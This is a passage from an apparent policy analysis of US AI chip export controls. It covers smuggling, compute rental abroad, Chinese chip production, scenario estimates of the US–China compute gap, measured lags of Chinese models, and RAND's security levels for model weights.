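Chinese companies have also stockpiled chipmaking equipment. The committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the main foreign toolmakers. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for machines that print chip patterns, made 26 per cent of its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machine sales to China in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2024. Most of these purchases were legal, because the rules restricted sales of many tools only to certain factories. A factory can use these machines for many years, so later restrictions will take a long time to have their full effect.

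### Smuggling

CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because researchers have to infer the total from court cases, resale offers and trade figures. At $30,000 each, 140,000 chips would be worth about $4 billion. That is more than the $1 billion of trade that Amodei thinks a buyer can hide, but less than the $10 billion he thinks a buyer would struggle to hide.

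Prosecutions give better evidence of how chips are smuggled than of how many. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of restricted chips through a front company, ALX Solutions. The House committee describes at least 21 shipments through Singapore and Malaysia, with payments coming from companies in Hong Kong and China instead of the supposed buyers. At the same price per chip, $30 million buys a thousand chips, so reaching the middle estimate would take 140 schemes of that size or a few very large ones.

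The new licence requirement for Singapore and Malaysia directly targets such routes, although smugglers can move to other countries. BIS can add countries to the list, but it will usually learn of a new route only after some chips have passed through it.

### Renting in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without smuggling them, and single contracts can be large. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly used Aolani Cloud to deploy about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion. Measured by TPP, those chips equal about 82,000 H100s and exceed the new threshold more than a hundredfold. The House committee cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in Southeast Asian data centres. According to the committee, Chinese companies train models on rented American chips abroad and use domestic chips largely for simpler inference work.

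These reports cover particular companies, and many contracts may be unreported. Data centres' chip imports give a rough upper limit, but some of those chips serve local and American customers.

US authorities had been investigating one provider, Megaspeed of Singapore, for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, cites reports that the Commerce Department stalled a proposed Entity List designation for months. On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the list. A designation is an administrative decision and doesn't prove that a company broke the law. It mainly affects future supplies, while the remote access rule also governs what operators do with the chips they have.

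Renting computing power is probably the easiest workaround for Washington to restrict quickly. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide, it needs spare parts and new hardware from American suppliers, and its owners usually have other customers they could lose. But an operator that already has its chips and does not expect to get more has less reason to comply.

### Chips made in China

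Huawei's Ascend 910C is the leading Chinese AI chip. The House committee describes it as roughly comparable to Nvidia's H100, which was introduced in 2022. The committee also cites an estimate by US officials that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. If so, the reported H200 approvals alone amounted to about twice Huawei's annual output.

Two shortages limit production, the first of which is in processors. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has no access to extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns, because the Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019. SMIC has to make its 7-nanometre chips with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. This takes more steps, with more chances for error, which tends to lower yield, the share of chips that work. A factory with a 30 per cent yield needs three times as many wafers (the silicon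 discs on which it prints chips) as one with a 90 per cent yield for the same number of working chips. SMIC doesn't publish its yields for these chips, so outside estimates of output depend heavily on guesses about them.

The committee writes that SMIC has not yet made advanced logic chips at production volume. It must mean volume by the standards of the leading foundries, since it also describes continuing 7-nanometre production in China. The committee cites press reports that Chinese factories were upgrading old ASML machines with second-hand parts and outside engineers, and that another company, Huali Microelectronics, was preparing a new 7-nanometre line.

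China is also short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its main memory maker, CXMT, had not begun mass-producing HBM when the committee wrote, so the country had almost no domestic supply. A processor without HBM is of little use for frontier AI, so the number of finished chips China can make depends on whichever component is scarcer. While memory is the scarcer one, better yields at SMIC would not raise that number.

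Past output also makes Chinese chip manufacturing look more capable than it is. In October 2024, researchers found a processor made by Taiwan's TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC had made nearly three million of these processors for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own and passed them to Huawei. The 910C combines two of them, so three million would be enough for about 1.5 million chips if none were lost and Huawei had enough memory. Many Ascend chips that seem to show Chinese self-reliance may therefore contain Taiwanese processors and foreign memory.

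Software is another obstacle. Most Chinese developers still depend on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and a dozen domestic chipmakers offer alternatives that don't work with one another. A chip that matches the H100's specifications can deliver less if its users have to rewrite their programs and fix faults that Nvidia resolved years ago.

### What Congress could add

The House committee wants laws against several of these channels. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS clear authority over rented compute. The AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for advanced chips going to countries of concern, and the SCALE Act would tie export limits to what China can make itself. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, which would make smuggling riskier. The MATCH Act would extend controls on chipmaking tools from particular factories to the whole of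 China and forbid companies to service controlled tools in advanced Chinese factories. The United States would first ask its allies to adopt the same restrictions, then act alone if they refused.

In mid-November 2026, WilmerHale still described the Remote Access Security Act as a proposal. Any of these bills that has not become law when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. For now, BIS can tighten or loosen most of the controls by itself, as it did with the H20 and H200.

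### Two scenarios for the compute gap

Rhodium tried to estimate how much the choice between looser and tighter controls matters. It compared the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump bargains with China and allows Chinese companies to rent compute from large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on remote access, suppress smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Strict enforcement widens the 2027 gap from 6 times to 12 times, while under the transactional policy the gap peaks that year at 7 times. By 2030, the results also depend on how quickly Chinese chip production grows.

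| Compute gap in 2030 | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If the American total is about the same with or without strict enforcement, doubling the gap in 2027 means halving the compute available to Chinese companies. On Rhodium's figures, about half of that compute comes through channels that strict enforcement would close.

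If the American total in 2030 is set at 100 units in every scenario, Chinese companies have 20 units under the transactional policy if Chinese production grows slowly and 33 if it grows quickly. Under strict enforcement, they have 6 and 20. Strict enforcement therefore removes about 14 units at either rate of growth, and faster growth adds about 14 under either policy. American policy and Chinese manufacturing matter about equally in these scenarios.

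The effects are smaller when measured in months of lag. If each doubling of the ratio adds 3.25 months to the lag, as in the simple model without leaks, strict enforcement adds about 3.25 months in 2027. By 2030, it adds between 2.4 months if Chinese production grows quickly and 5.7 months if it grows slowly. These conversions are rough because Rhodium compares whole countries instead of leading developers. Strict enforcement would still roughly halve the number of model copies that Chinese companies could run in 2027.

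Rhodium considers both scenarios extreme and expects a muddled path between them, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House will keep Washington from committing fully to either policy. Under the November rule, BIS could refuse most licences, as in the strict enforcement scenario, or approve rentals by favoured companies, as in the transactional one. Rhodium also stresses that either policy requires the government to stop smuggling and unregulated rentals first. Washington can't control Chinese access to computing power through American cloud companies if Chinese customers can still get it from those other sources.

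### Whether restrictions speed up Chinese chipmaking

Huang and other critics argue that controls build up the industry they are meant to hold back. Few Chinese companies would choose Huawei's chips if they could buy Nvidia's. When they can't, their money funds Huawei's next design. Larger orders give SMIC more practice, which improves yields, and thousands of programmers forced off CUDA gradually make the domestic software usable. These gains would remain even if Washington later relaxed the controls. In their view, the United States would get a larger lead for a few years, then face a competitor that no longer needs its chips and sells its own around the world. It would also lose the ability to threaten China with a cutoff.

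This argument is hard to test because nobody can observe how Chinese chipmaking would have developed without the controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing was already funding the industry before they began, so growth since 2022 is not all a response to them. The production data are also poor. China could make an estimated 200,000 chips at most in 2025, so it was still far from self-reliance three years after the first rule. But one year's figure is little evidence of how fast output is growing, and new factories take years to build.

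Chipmaking tools offer a better comparison. China has been unable to buy EUV machines since 2019, so by the critics' argument it has had a strong incentive to replace them for more than seven years. According to the House committee, China still cannot make 5-nanometre chips at scale. DUV machines remained widely available, and Chinese factories used them to reach 7 nanometres. So far, access to foreign tools has helped China's chip industry more than being denied them has.

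A Chinese company that buys H200s has less need for Ascends, whereas DUV machines let Chinese chipmakers produce more of them. The critics' argument is therefore much stronger against restrictions on chips than against restrictions on tools. Withholding chips while selling the tools would encourage Chinese production the most, and American and allied policy came fairly close to that for much of the period since 2022.

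Even for chips, the argument depends on American sales taking customers from Huawei, which Beijing can prevent. The committee reports that China was directing simpler work to domestic chips while importing H200s to keep its best models competitive. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". If Beijing reserves part of the market for Huawei anyway, American sales add to China's computing power without taking away much of Huawei's income. They would still slow the growth of Chinese software for advanced training, because companies prefer Nvidia for that work.

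Rhodium's scenarios indicate how much the controls would have to speed up Chinese production to cancel their own benefit by 2030. Suppose Chinese production would grow quickly under strict enforcement and slowly under the transactional policy, and enforcement caused the whole difference. The gap in 2030 would then be 5 times under either policy, so the controls would have given the United States a larger lead in the years before 2030 but not in 2030 itself. If the controls caused only half of the extra growth, Chinese companies would have about 13 units of compute under strict enforcement and 20 under the transactional policy, so the gap would be nearly 8 times under strict enforcement and 5 times under the transactional policy.

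The controls therefore still help preserve a lead until 2030 unless they account for nearly all of the difference between slow and fast growth in Chinese production. So large an effect is unlikely given the tool data, especially if Washington and its allies restrict tools as well. The critics have a better case over a longer period, because extra Chinese factories would keep adding compute every year after the early advantage had faded. The weight their case deserves depends partly on whether the next few years of AI development matter more than the years after that, which Anthropic believes and Huang does not.

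## Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

If chip controls work, Chinese models should trail American ones by more than they would have without the controls. Researchers can measure the actual lag to within a few months but can't observe what it would have been without the controls, so the dispute is mostly about how much of the lag the controls caused.

### How far behind Chinese models are

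DeepSeek's V4 Pro was two, five or eight months behind the frontier when it came out in April 2026, depending on who tested it. On the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that DeepSeek picked for its technical report, V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were two months old. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran nine benchmarks in five fields and put the lag at about eight months. The UK's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that V4 Pro did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old.

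Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests so that the result depends less on any one of them. It uses item response theory, a statistical method from exam design that estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together. For every day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and counts the months since an American model first beat that score. This lag has averaged seven months, with a maximum of 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4. At the end of 2025 the lag was about eight months, because no Chinese model had yet beaten OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

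A more recent comparison, between open-weight and closed models, gives a shorter lag. It is a rough substitute for the national comparison because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models trailed by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. But it also estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take almost seven months. OpenAI took eight and a half months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month figure may therefore understate how far behind open-weight models were.

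In July 2026, UK AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. UK AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the lag shrank on this measure.

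Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the same month. scaling01 calculated from early test results that the model was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. The same method gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. The latest estimate is second-hand. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that Epoch had put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

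| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023–2025 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | January–May 2026 | 4 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | April 2026 | About 8 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
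| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Epoch AI, as reported by Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 |

All of these are backward-looking. Someone deciding how long to guard a model needs the forward-looking lag, the time until Chinese models match today's frontier. If American models are improving faster than Chinese ones, this lag is longer than the backward-looking one. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' scores and projected that they would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview about 11 months after its announcement in April 2026.

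### What distorts the figures

Release dates make the American lead look shorter than it is, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to correct for this. Chinese developers tend to release models quickly, but Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it was announced. The public had to wait until June for Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 thinks is a smaller model derived from Mythos. A Chinese model that matched Fable 5 in December 2026 would be six months behind by release date, but more than nine months behind measured from when Anthropic's staff first had the capability.

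The trend in the lag would still be right if American companies always waited equally long to release their models, but they may have waited longer in 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that in June the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5. scaling01 suspects that legal uncertainty led companies to hold back their strongest models that summer. If so, these delays would explain part of the apparent Chinese catch-up.

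The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. Kimi K3 came first in a ranking of models' ability to program web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which a model acts through software over many steps), and none tested hacking or serious mathematics. Kimi K3 did worse at both. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

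On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on the simulated company network and the best American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes also gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models used 20 of these flaws to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

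Developers can also tune a model to the tests. *GLM-5.3*, a post in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, says that mild tuning is standard across the industry and that many companies buy training data for benchmarks on which they are behind. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 194 pairs of results and found that developers' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between Chinese and American developers. Comparing a Chinese company's own score with an independent score for an American model would therefore favour the Chinese model, but comparing two developers' own scores, or two independent ones, need not.

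Private tests are a better safeguard against models being tuned to the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 90 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 91 per cent. On CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs into other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60 per cent. Tuning may not explain all of the wider gap, because the programming test also requires longer stretches of work. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results.

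News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which does not translate into months. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent between the top models, citing Stanford's AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a gap of 3 per cent, citing an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence who compared scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. When models get most answers right, even a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in scores. The analyst found that the gap had shrunk from 15 per cent earlier in the year. But in late November, Tom's Hardware reported scores of 65 and 47 for the best American and Chinese models on Artificial Analysis' index, a gap of 28 per cent. By then, Anthropic had released a new model and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests.

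Together, the broader measurements suggest that the lag in 2026 was five to eight months by release date, and perhaps two months longer by internal use. The lag probably narrowed somewhat between 2025 and the summer of 2026, at least in hacking. There are signs that it widened again in the autumn, but too few to be confident.

### Signs of a compute shortage

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (AI Frontiers, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, 2025). His complaint is somewhat more credible because it contradicts the official line that restrictions only spur China on. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 also says that the model has narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

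Epoch's estimates of training compute support these statements. DeepSeek V3 took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations to train in late 2024. Over the following year, most leading Chinese open-weight models took between 3 and 7 × 10²⁴. OpenAI had used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 before March 2023, and may have used 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 in 2025. Nearly three years after GPT-4, Chinese developers were training most of their best open models with at most a third of its compute. Alibaba's closed Qwen3-Max took more, perhaps 1.5 × 10²⁵. Either a shortage of chips or a shortage of money would explain this pattern.

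Companies short of chips can also limit customers' access to their models. DeepSeek restricted paid access after the success of R1 in early 2025, presumably because it could not run enough copies of its models. In January 2026 Z.ai capped daily sales of new subscriptions to its coding service after demand outgrew its capacity and users complained of slow responses at busy hours. Wang Qi, an executive at Tencent's cloud business, warned in 2025 that a shortage of advanced chips could slow the adoption of AI by making it scarcer or more expensive.

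A company in any country can run out of computing capacity after a sudden success, so rationing alone doesn't prove that export controls caused the shortage. But a company that can buy more chips will usually fix the shortage within months, so repeated or lasting limits would be better evidence than a few weeks of rationing after a popular release.

The AI Frontiers commentary cites media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips may be idle, many of them in badly run data centres that state-owned companies built. These reports fit poorly with a general shortage. If the idle chips are spread over many small sites, they are of little use for a large training run, but they could do some of the inference that companies claim to lack chips for.

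Chinese developers also charge low prices. An attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer short of inference chips would usually raise its prices. The low prices could also come from a price war, more efficient models, or open weights, which let other companies offer the same model. Even so, they make it unlikely that every Chinese developer is severely short of inference chips.

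### The delays reported in November 2026

The most specific evidence of a slowdown is a Reuters report of 26 November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It contains one observed delay and several forecasts, all from anonymous sources.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion weights, in November but had not done so, according to two of these people. One of them attributed the delay partly to American companies' improving defences against distillation, and expected the new chip rule to push the release from the end of the year to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, but that could grow to 12 or more if the company lost all its overseas compute. When Reuters reported this, neither the delay into 2027 nor the longer interval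 at Moonshot had happened yet.

The rule on remote access took effect only a week before the report, and existing rentals don't need a licence until February 2027. Unless operators cut off customers early, the rule can hardly have caused the delay up to the time of the report. Tom's Hardware attributes the delay to reduced access to chips, but Reuters' account fits an explanation based on distillation better, at least until late November.

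Z.ai did release GLM-5.4 that week. It builds on an existing model of 750 billion weights, and the company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three to four times as large. If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai will have offset part of the delay with a smaller model.

The longer interval between releases that Moonshot forecasts would increase its lag modestly or severely, depending on how much each new model improves on the last. If every model is six months behind the frontier on the day of its release, then with a release every six months, the lag grows to 12 months before the next model arrives and averages nine. With a release every 12 months, the lag grows to 18 months and averages 12, an increase of three months. If each model instead brings only as much improvement as six months used to bring, Moonshot falls another six months behind every year.

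People close to these companies may exaggerate the damage to win licences or support from Beijing, or play it down to reassure investors. The report cites no documents that would show which. The missed November date is the best-supported part of its account, because two people gave the date and anyone could see that the model had not appeared.

### What DeepSeek V3 and R1 showed

The best-known evidence against the controls is almost two years old. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and reported that the final training run took 2.8 million hours of chip time on 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.6 million. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* contrasts this with the tens of millions that American companies were spending, and notes that when investors took notice in January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

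The reported chip time is plausible. V3 uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At roughly six operations per weight per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.8 million chip-hours, this is about 330 trillion operations a second for each chip, or a third of the H800's peak speed on 16-bit numbers, which a well-run company can achieve.

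The price, however, covered only a single training run. DeepSeek made clear that it excluded salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips. Amodei replied in his January 2025 essay that DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. He judged V3 to be about as good as American models that were seven to ten months older. Since the cost of reaching a given capability had been falling about fourfold a year, he thought a cheaper model of that quality was to be expected anyway.

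The first version of the rules relied on slow links between chips to prevent large training runs, and DeepSeek's V3 is strong evidence that this approach was ineffective. DeepSeek's engineers arranged the training so that the H800 chips exchanged data while calculating, which avoided much of the delay. But the H800 calculates as fast as the H100, so V3 provides little evidence of how a developer would fare without chips of that speed.

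DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, after training V3 further with reinforcement learning. R1 matched much of what OpenAI's o1 had first shown four months earlier. DeepSeek later said this extra training cost $294,000. Amodei argued that this kind of training was so new that small sums still brought large gains, which let several companies catch up for a while. He expected companies with more chips to pull ahead again as spending grew.

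Amodei expected Chinese developers to fall further behind, but 18 months later, in the summer of 2026, that hadn't happened in any obvious way. If compute alone determined how far they lagged, the lags should have grown after early 2025, yet most measurements show them stable or shrinking. Distillation may have compensated for the limited compute. Amodei's explanation of R1 can still be right even though the lags didn't visibly widen.

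### Efficiency and the narrow lag of 2026

Chinese developers have got far more out of their compute than GPT-4's developers did. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, took about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored about 20 points higher on Epoch's index. The frontier advances 14 points a year, so that gain equals well over a year of progress. Much of it came from methods that American companies also have, so it narrows the lag only to the extent that Chinese developers are ahead in efficiency, and ChinaTalk and Epoch both doubt that they are. Chinese inventions also reach American companies through published papers.

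Efficiency gains that everyone shares can still help a follower if extra compute brings the leader diminishing returns. But judging by Epoch's straight trend line, the leaders have kept gaining from more compute.

The AI Frontiers commentary, from July 2025, concluded that the controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models. It credited them with two other effects: restrictions on chipmaking tools had kept Chinese chip production small, and Chinese companies had built almost no AI data centres abroad. The only case it found was a plan to install 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government then retracted. It also said the gap in quality between American and Chinese models might grow over the following year or two as American companies built larger clusters of chips.

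The following year supported its conclusion more than that warning. Chinese models also became more useful in practice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that almost nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Almost four years after the first chip rule in 2022, the controls had not left Chinese developers years behind.

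Z.ai's use of domestic chips could further weaken the case for controls. Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, a post on the model-sharing site, says GLM-5 reached its level of performance on Chinese hardware. If that is true of the whole training run, Chinese chips were good enough in early 2026 to train a model of that class. GLM-5 scored 146.6 on Epoch's index in February 2026, about the same as o3 from ten months earlier, so it doesn't show that domestic chips can support a model close to the frontier.

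### Why nobody can isolate the effect

There is no similar country without controls to compare with China, because only the United States and China produce models near the frontier. Chinese developers' lag before and after the controls can't be compared either, because the first chip rule dates from October 2022 and Epoch's data start in January 2023. The average lag of seven months was measured under the controls. Without them, the lag might have been five months or zero, or Chinese models might have been ahead.

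The controls have also never been tight for long. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies reportedly legally imported about 1 million of Nvidia's downgraded chips in 2024 alone, while others smuggled chips or rented them abroad. The record therefore shows the effects of leaky controls, and neither supporters nor critics can use it to prove whether tight ones would work.

Developers with less compute also tend to have less money. 80,000 Hours estimates that the combined revenue of China's six leading AI companies is about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. With so little revenue, the Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips than those two even without the controls. But the controls may also have reduced that revenue, since a developer without enough chips to serve new customers can't charge them. If so, a statistical analysis that held money constant would understate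 the controls' effect, while one that ignored money would overstate it. Liang's remark suggests that chips limited DeepSeek more than money did in 2024, though DeepSeek, unlike most of its competitors, had the backing of a rich hedge fund.

The controls could also weaken Chinese teams if good researchers who lack compute leave for companies with more of it. Those departures might not be recorded as an effect of the controls. But some researchers have returned to or stayed in China for reasons unrelated to chips.

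Distillation is the biggest complication in judging the controls' effect, because a shortage of chips makes it more attractive. A developer with little compute has more reason to copy because it is less able to generate its own training data and run its own experiments. If tighter controls led Chinese companies to copy more, the lag would have stayed narrow even though the controls were limiting compute as intended. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's poor results on hacking. The American models that outperformed it refuse many hacking requests, so there would have been few answers to copy. One weak subject is not enough to show this, as Moonshot may have cared more about coding.

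The lag also depends on what American companies do, so it can grow or shrink whether or not the controls work. If American companies spend more on chips every year, Chinese developers can get as many chips as before and still fall behind. If American companies wait longer before releasing a model, the measured lag shrinks without any Chinese progress.

The evidence indicates that Chinese developers have had less compute than they wanted, partly because of the controls, and that some have rationed service as a result. The lag has nevertheless stayed well under a year for most of the period. The data cannot show whether the controls added two months to it or six.

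### What losing rented compute would show in 2027

The November rule is the best test so far, because it should cut some Chinese developers off from a large amount of compute within a few months. Models released in early 2027 will have been trained mostly under the old rules, so any effect on the lag should appear in the second half of that year. Rationed service and missed release dates would appear sooner.

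Analysts will need to check that Chinese developers' compute actually fell. There are some early signs that it has. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, and that the rent for an Nvidia B300 chip fell by 7 per cent from the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. If Washington licenses most rentals, or Chinese companies make up the loss with H200s, a steady lag in 2027 will not show how much compute matters.

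If Chinese developers lose half their compute, as in Rhodium's strict scenario for 2027, the hypotheses about what determines the lag imply different outcomes.

| What mainly determines the lag | Lag in late 2027 | Developers that relied on rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Grows by about two to three months | Fall behind other Chinese developers |
| Copying from American models | Grows only if defences against distillation hold | Do about as well as other Chinese developers |
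| Money and talent | Hardly changes | Recover once they find other chips |

The estimate of two to three months comes from the simple model of the lag and assumes that distillation continues. The national lag alone will not be enough to separate the effects of compute and distillation. Comparing Chinese developers could help, because the new defences against distillation affect all of them, but they rely on different sources of compute. Moonshot apparently depends heavily on overseas compute, while Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips. If Moonshot slows down much more than DeepSeek in 2027, that would point to compute as the cause, whereas an equal slowdown would make the defences against distillation the likelier cause.

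The comparison has weaknesses. It involves a handful of companies, any of which may do badly in a given year for reasons specific to it. DeepSeek could lose months rewriting its software for Huawei's chips, which would hide Moonshot's disadvantage. Chinese developers also publish their weights and methods, so a company that loses its compute can build on the work of a company that still has it.

scaling01's forecast provides a yardstick from before the rule. Extending the trend up to July 2026, it has Chinese models reaching Mythos Preview's score around 7 March 2027, with a 90 per cent range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. The score for Mythos is itself an estimate, and the range treats it as exact. Still, a Chinese model that reached that level by March would be hard to reconcile with a serious slowdown. If none had done so by the end of the summer, Chinese progress would have fallen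 below its earlier trend, and the comparison between developers would be the best available guide to whether chips or copying was the cause.

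## How well model weights are protected, in practice and in law

Stealing model weights could shorten the American lead, but outsiders know little about how likely a theft is to succeed, because AI companies disclose few details of their security. American law controls chip exports in great detail but barely regulates the weights.

### RAND's five levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale of five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND defined each level by the strongest attacker it should usually stop. For the report, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal a model, ranging from cracked passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against other targets.

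| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Fewer people with access, software that hinders copying, two independent layers of defence |
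| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, software and hardware only from the company itself or extremely reliable suppliers, eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a company with excellent network security can still lose its weights through a spare copy on a badly protected machine.

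The large size of model weights helps defenders. If hardware limits the data leaving a building to 10 megabytes a second, copying out a four-terabyte model takes more than four and a half days, and somebody may notice. But a building that sends customers 100 million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs a limit of at least 400 megabytes a second, and at that rate the whole model could leave in under three hours. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would work well without disturbing customers, while others expected them to fail and severely harm legitimate use.

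In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A leading state may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found, and it can assign a dedicated team to a single target. It can also reuse tools built for earlier operations, so it has already paid most of the cost of a new one. A commercial model has to stay online to serve customers, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products could protect an internet-connected system from such an attacker.

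RAND recommended developing hardware that would guard the weights while still letting the model answer requests. Companies would also have to rethink how they build data centres, and some of this work could take years. RAND also expected companies to need help from national security agencies.

Each security level (SL) is defined by the result it must achieve, and the measures listed for it are educated guesses about how to achieve that result. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best operations. A company that adopts every measure on the SL4 list therefore can't be certain it has SL4 security.

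### What companies have said since

RAND's assessment is now two and a half years old, and it is hard to say how far companies have moved up the scale since. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI developers do not state their levels publicly. The speaker added that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though this was becoming less common. A company that allows this does not meet SL2 on that point.

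Anthropic has said more about its security than most AI developers. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that by early 2025 the company had built up an internal security team and announced searches of its offices for hidden surveillance devices. Anthropic also promised stronger protections before releasing any model that could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons.

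Others have started to plan for SL5. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Sella Nevo, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, which would give the United States the option of protecting AI systems from even the most capable states. In May 2026, a group of specialists published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is meant to turn that goal into requirements for data centres where researchers can still work productively. Toner's description of weight theft that year as "non-trivial but possible" also suggests that companies had not reached SL5.

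### Anthropic's postponed training run

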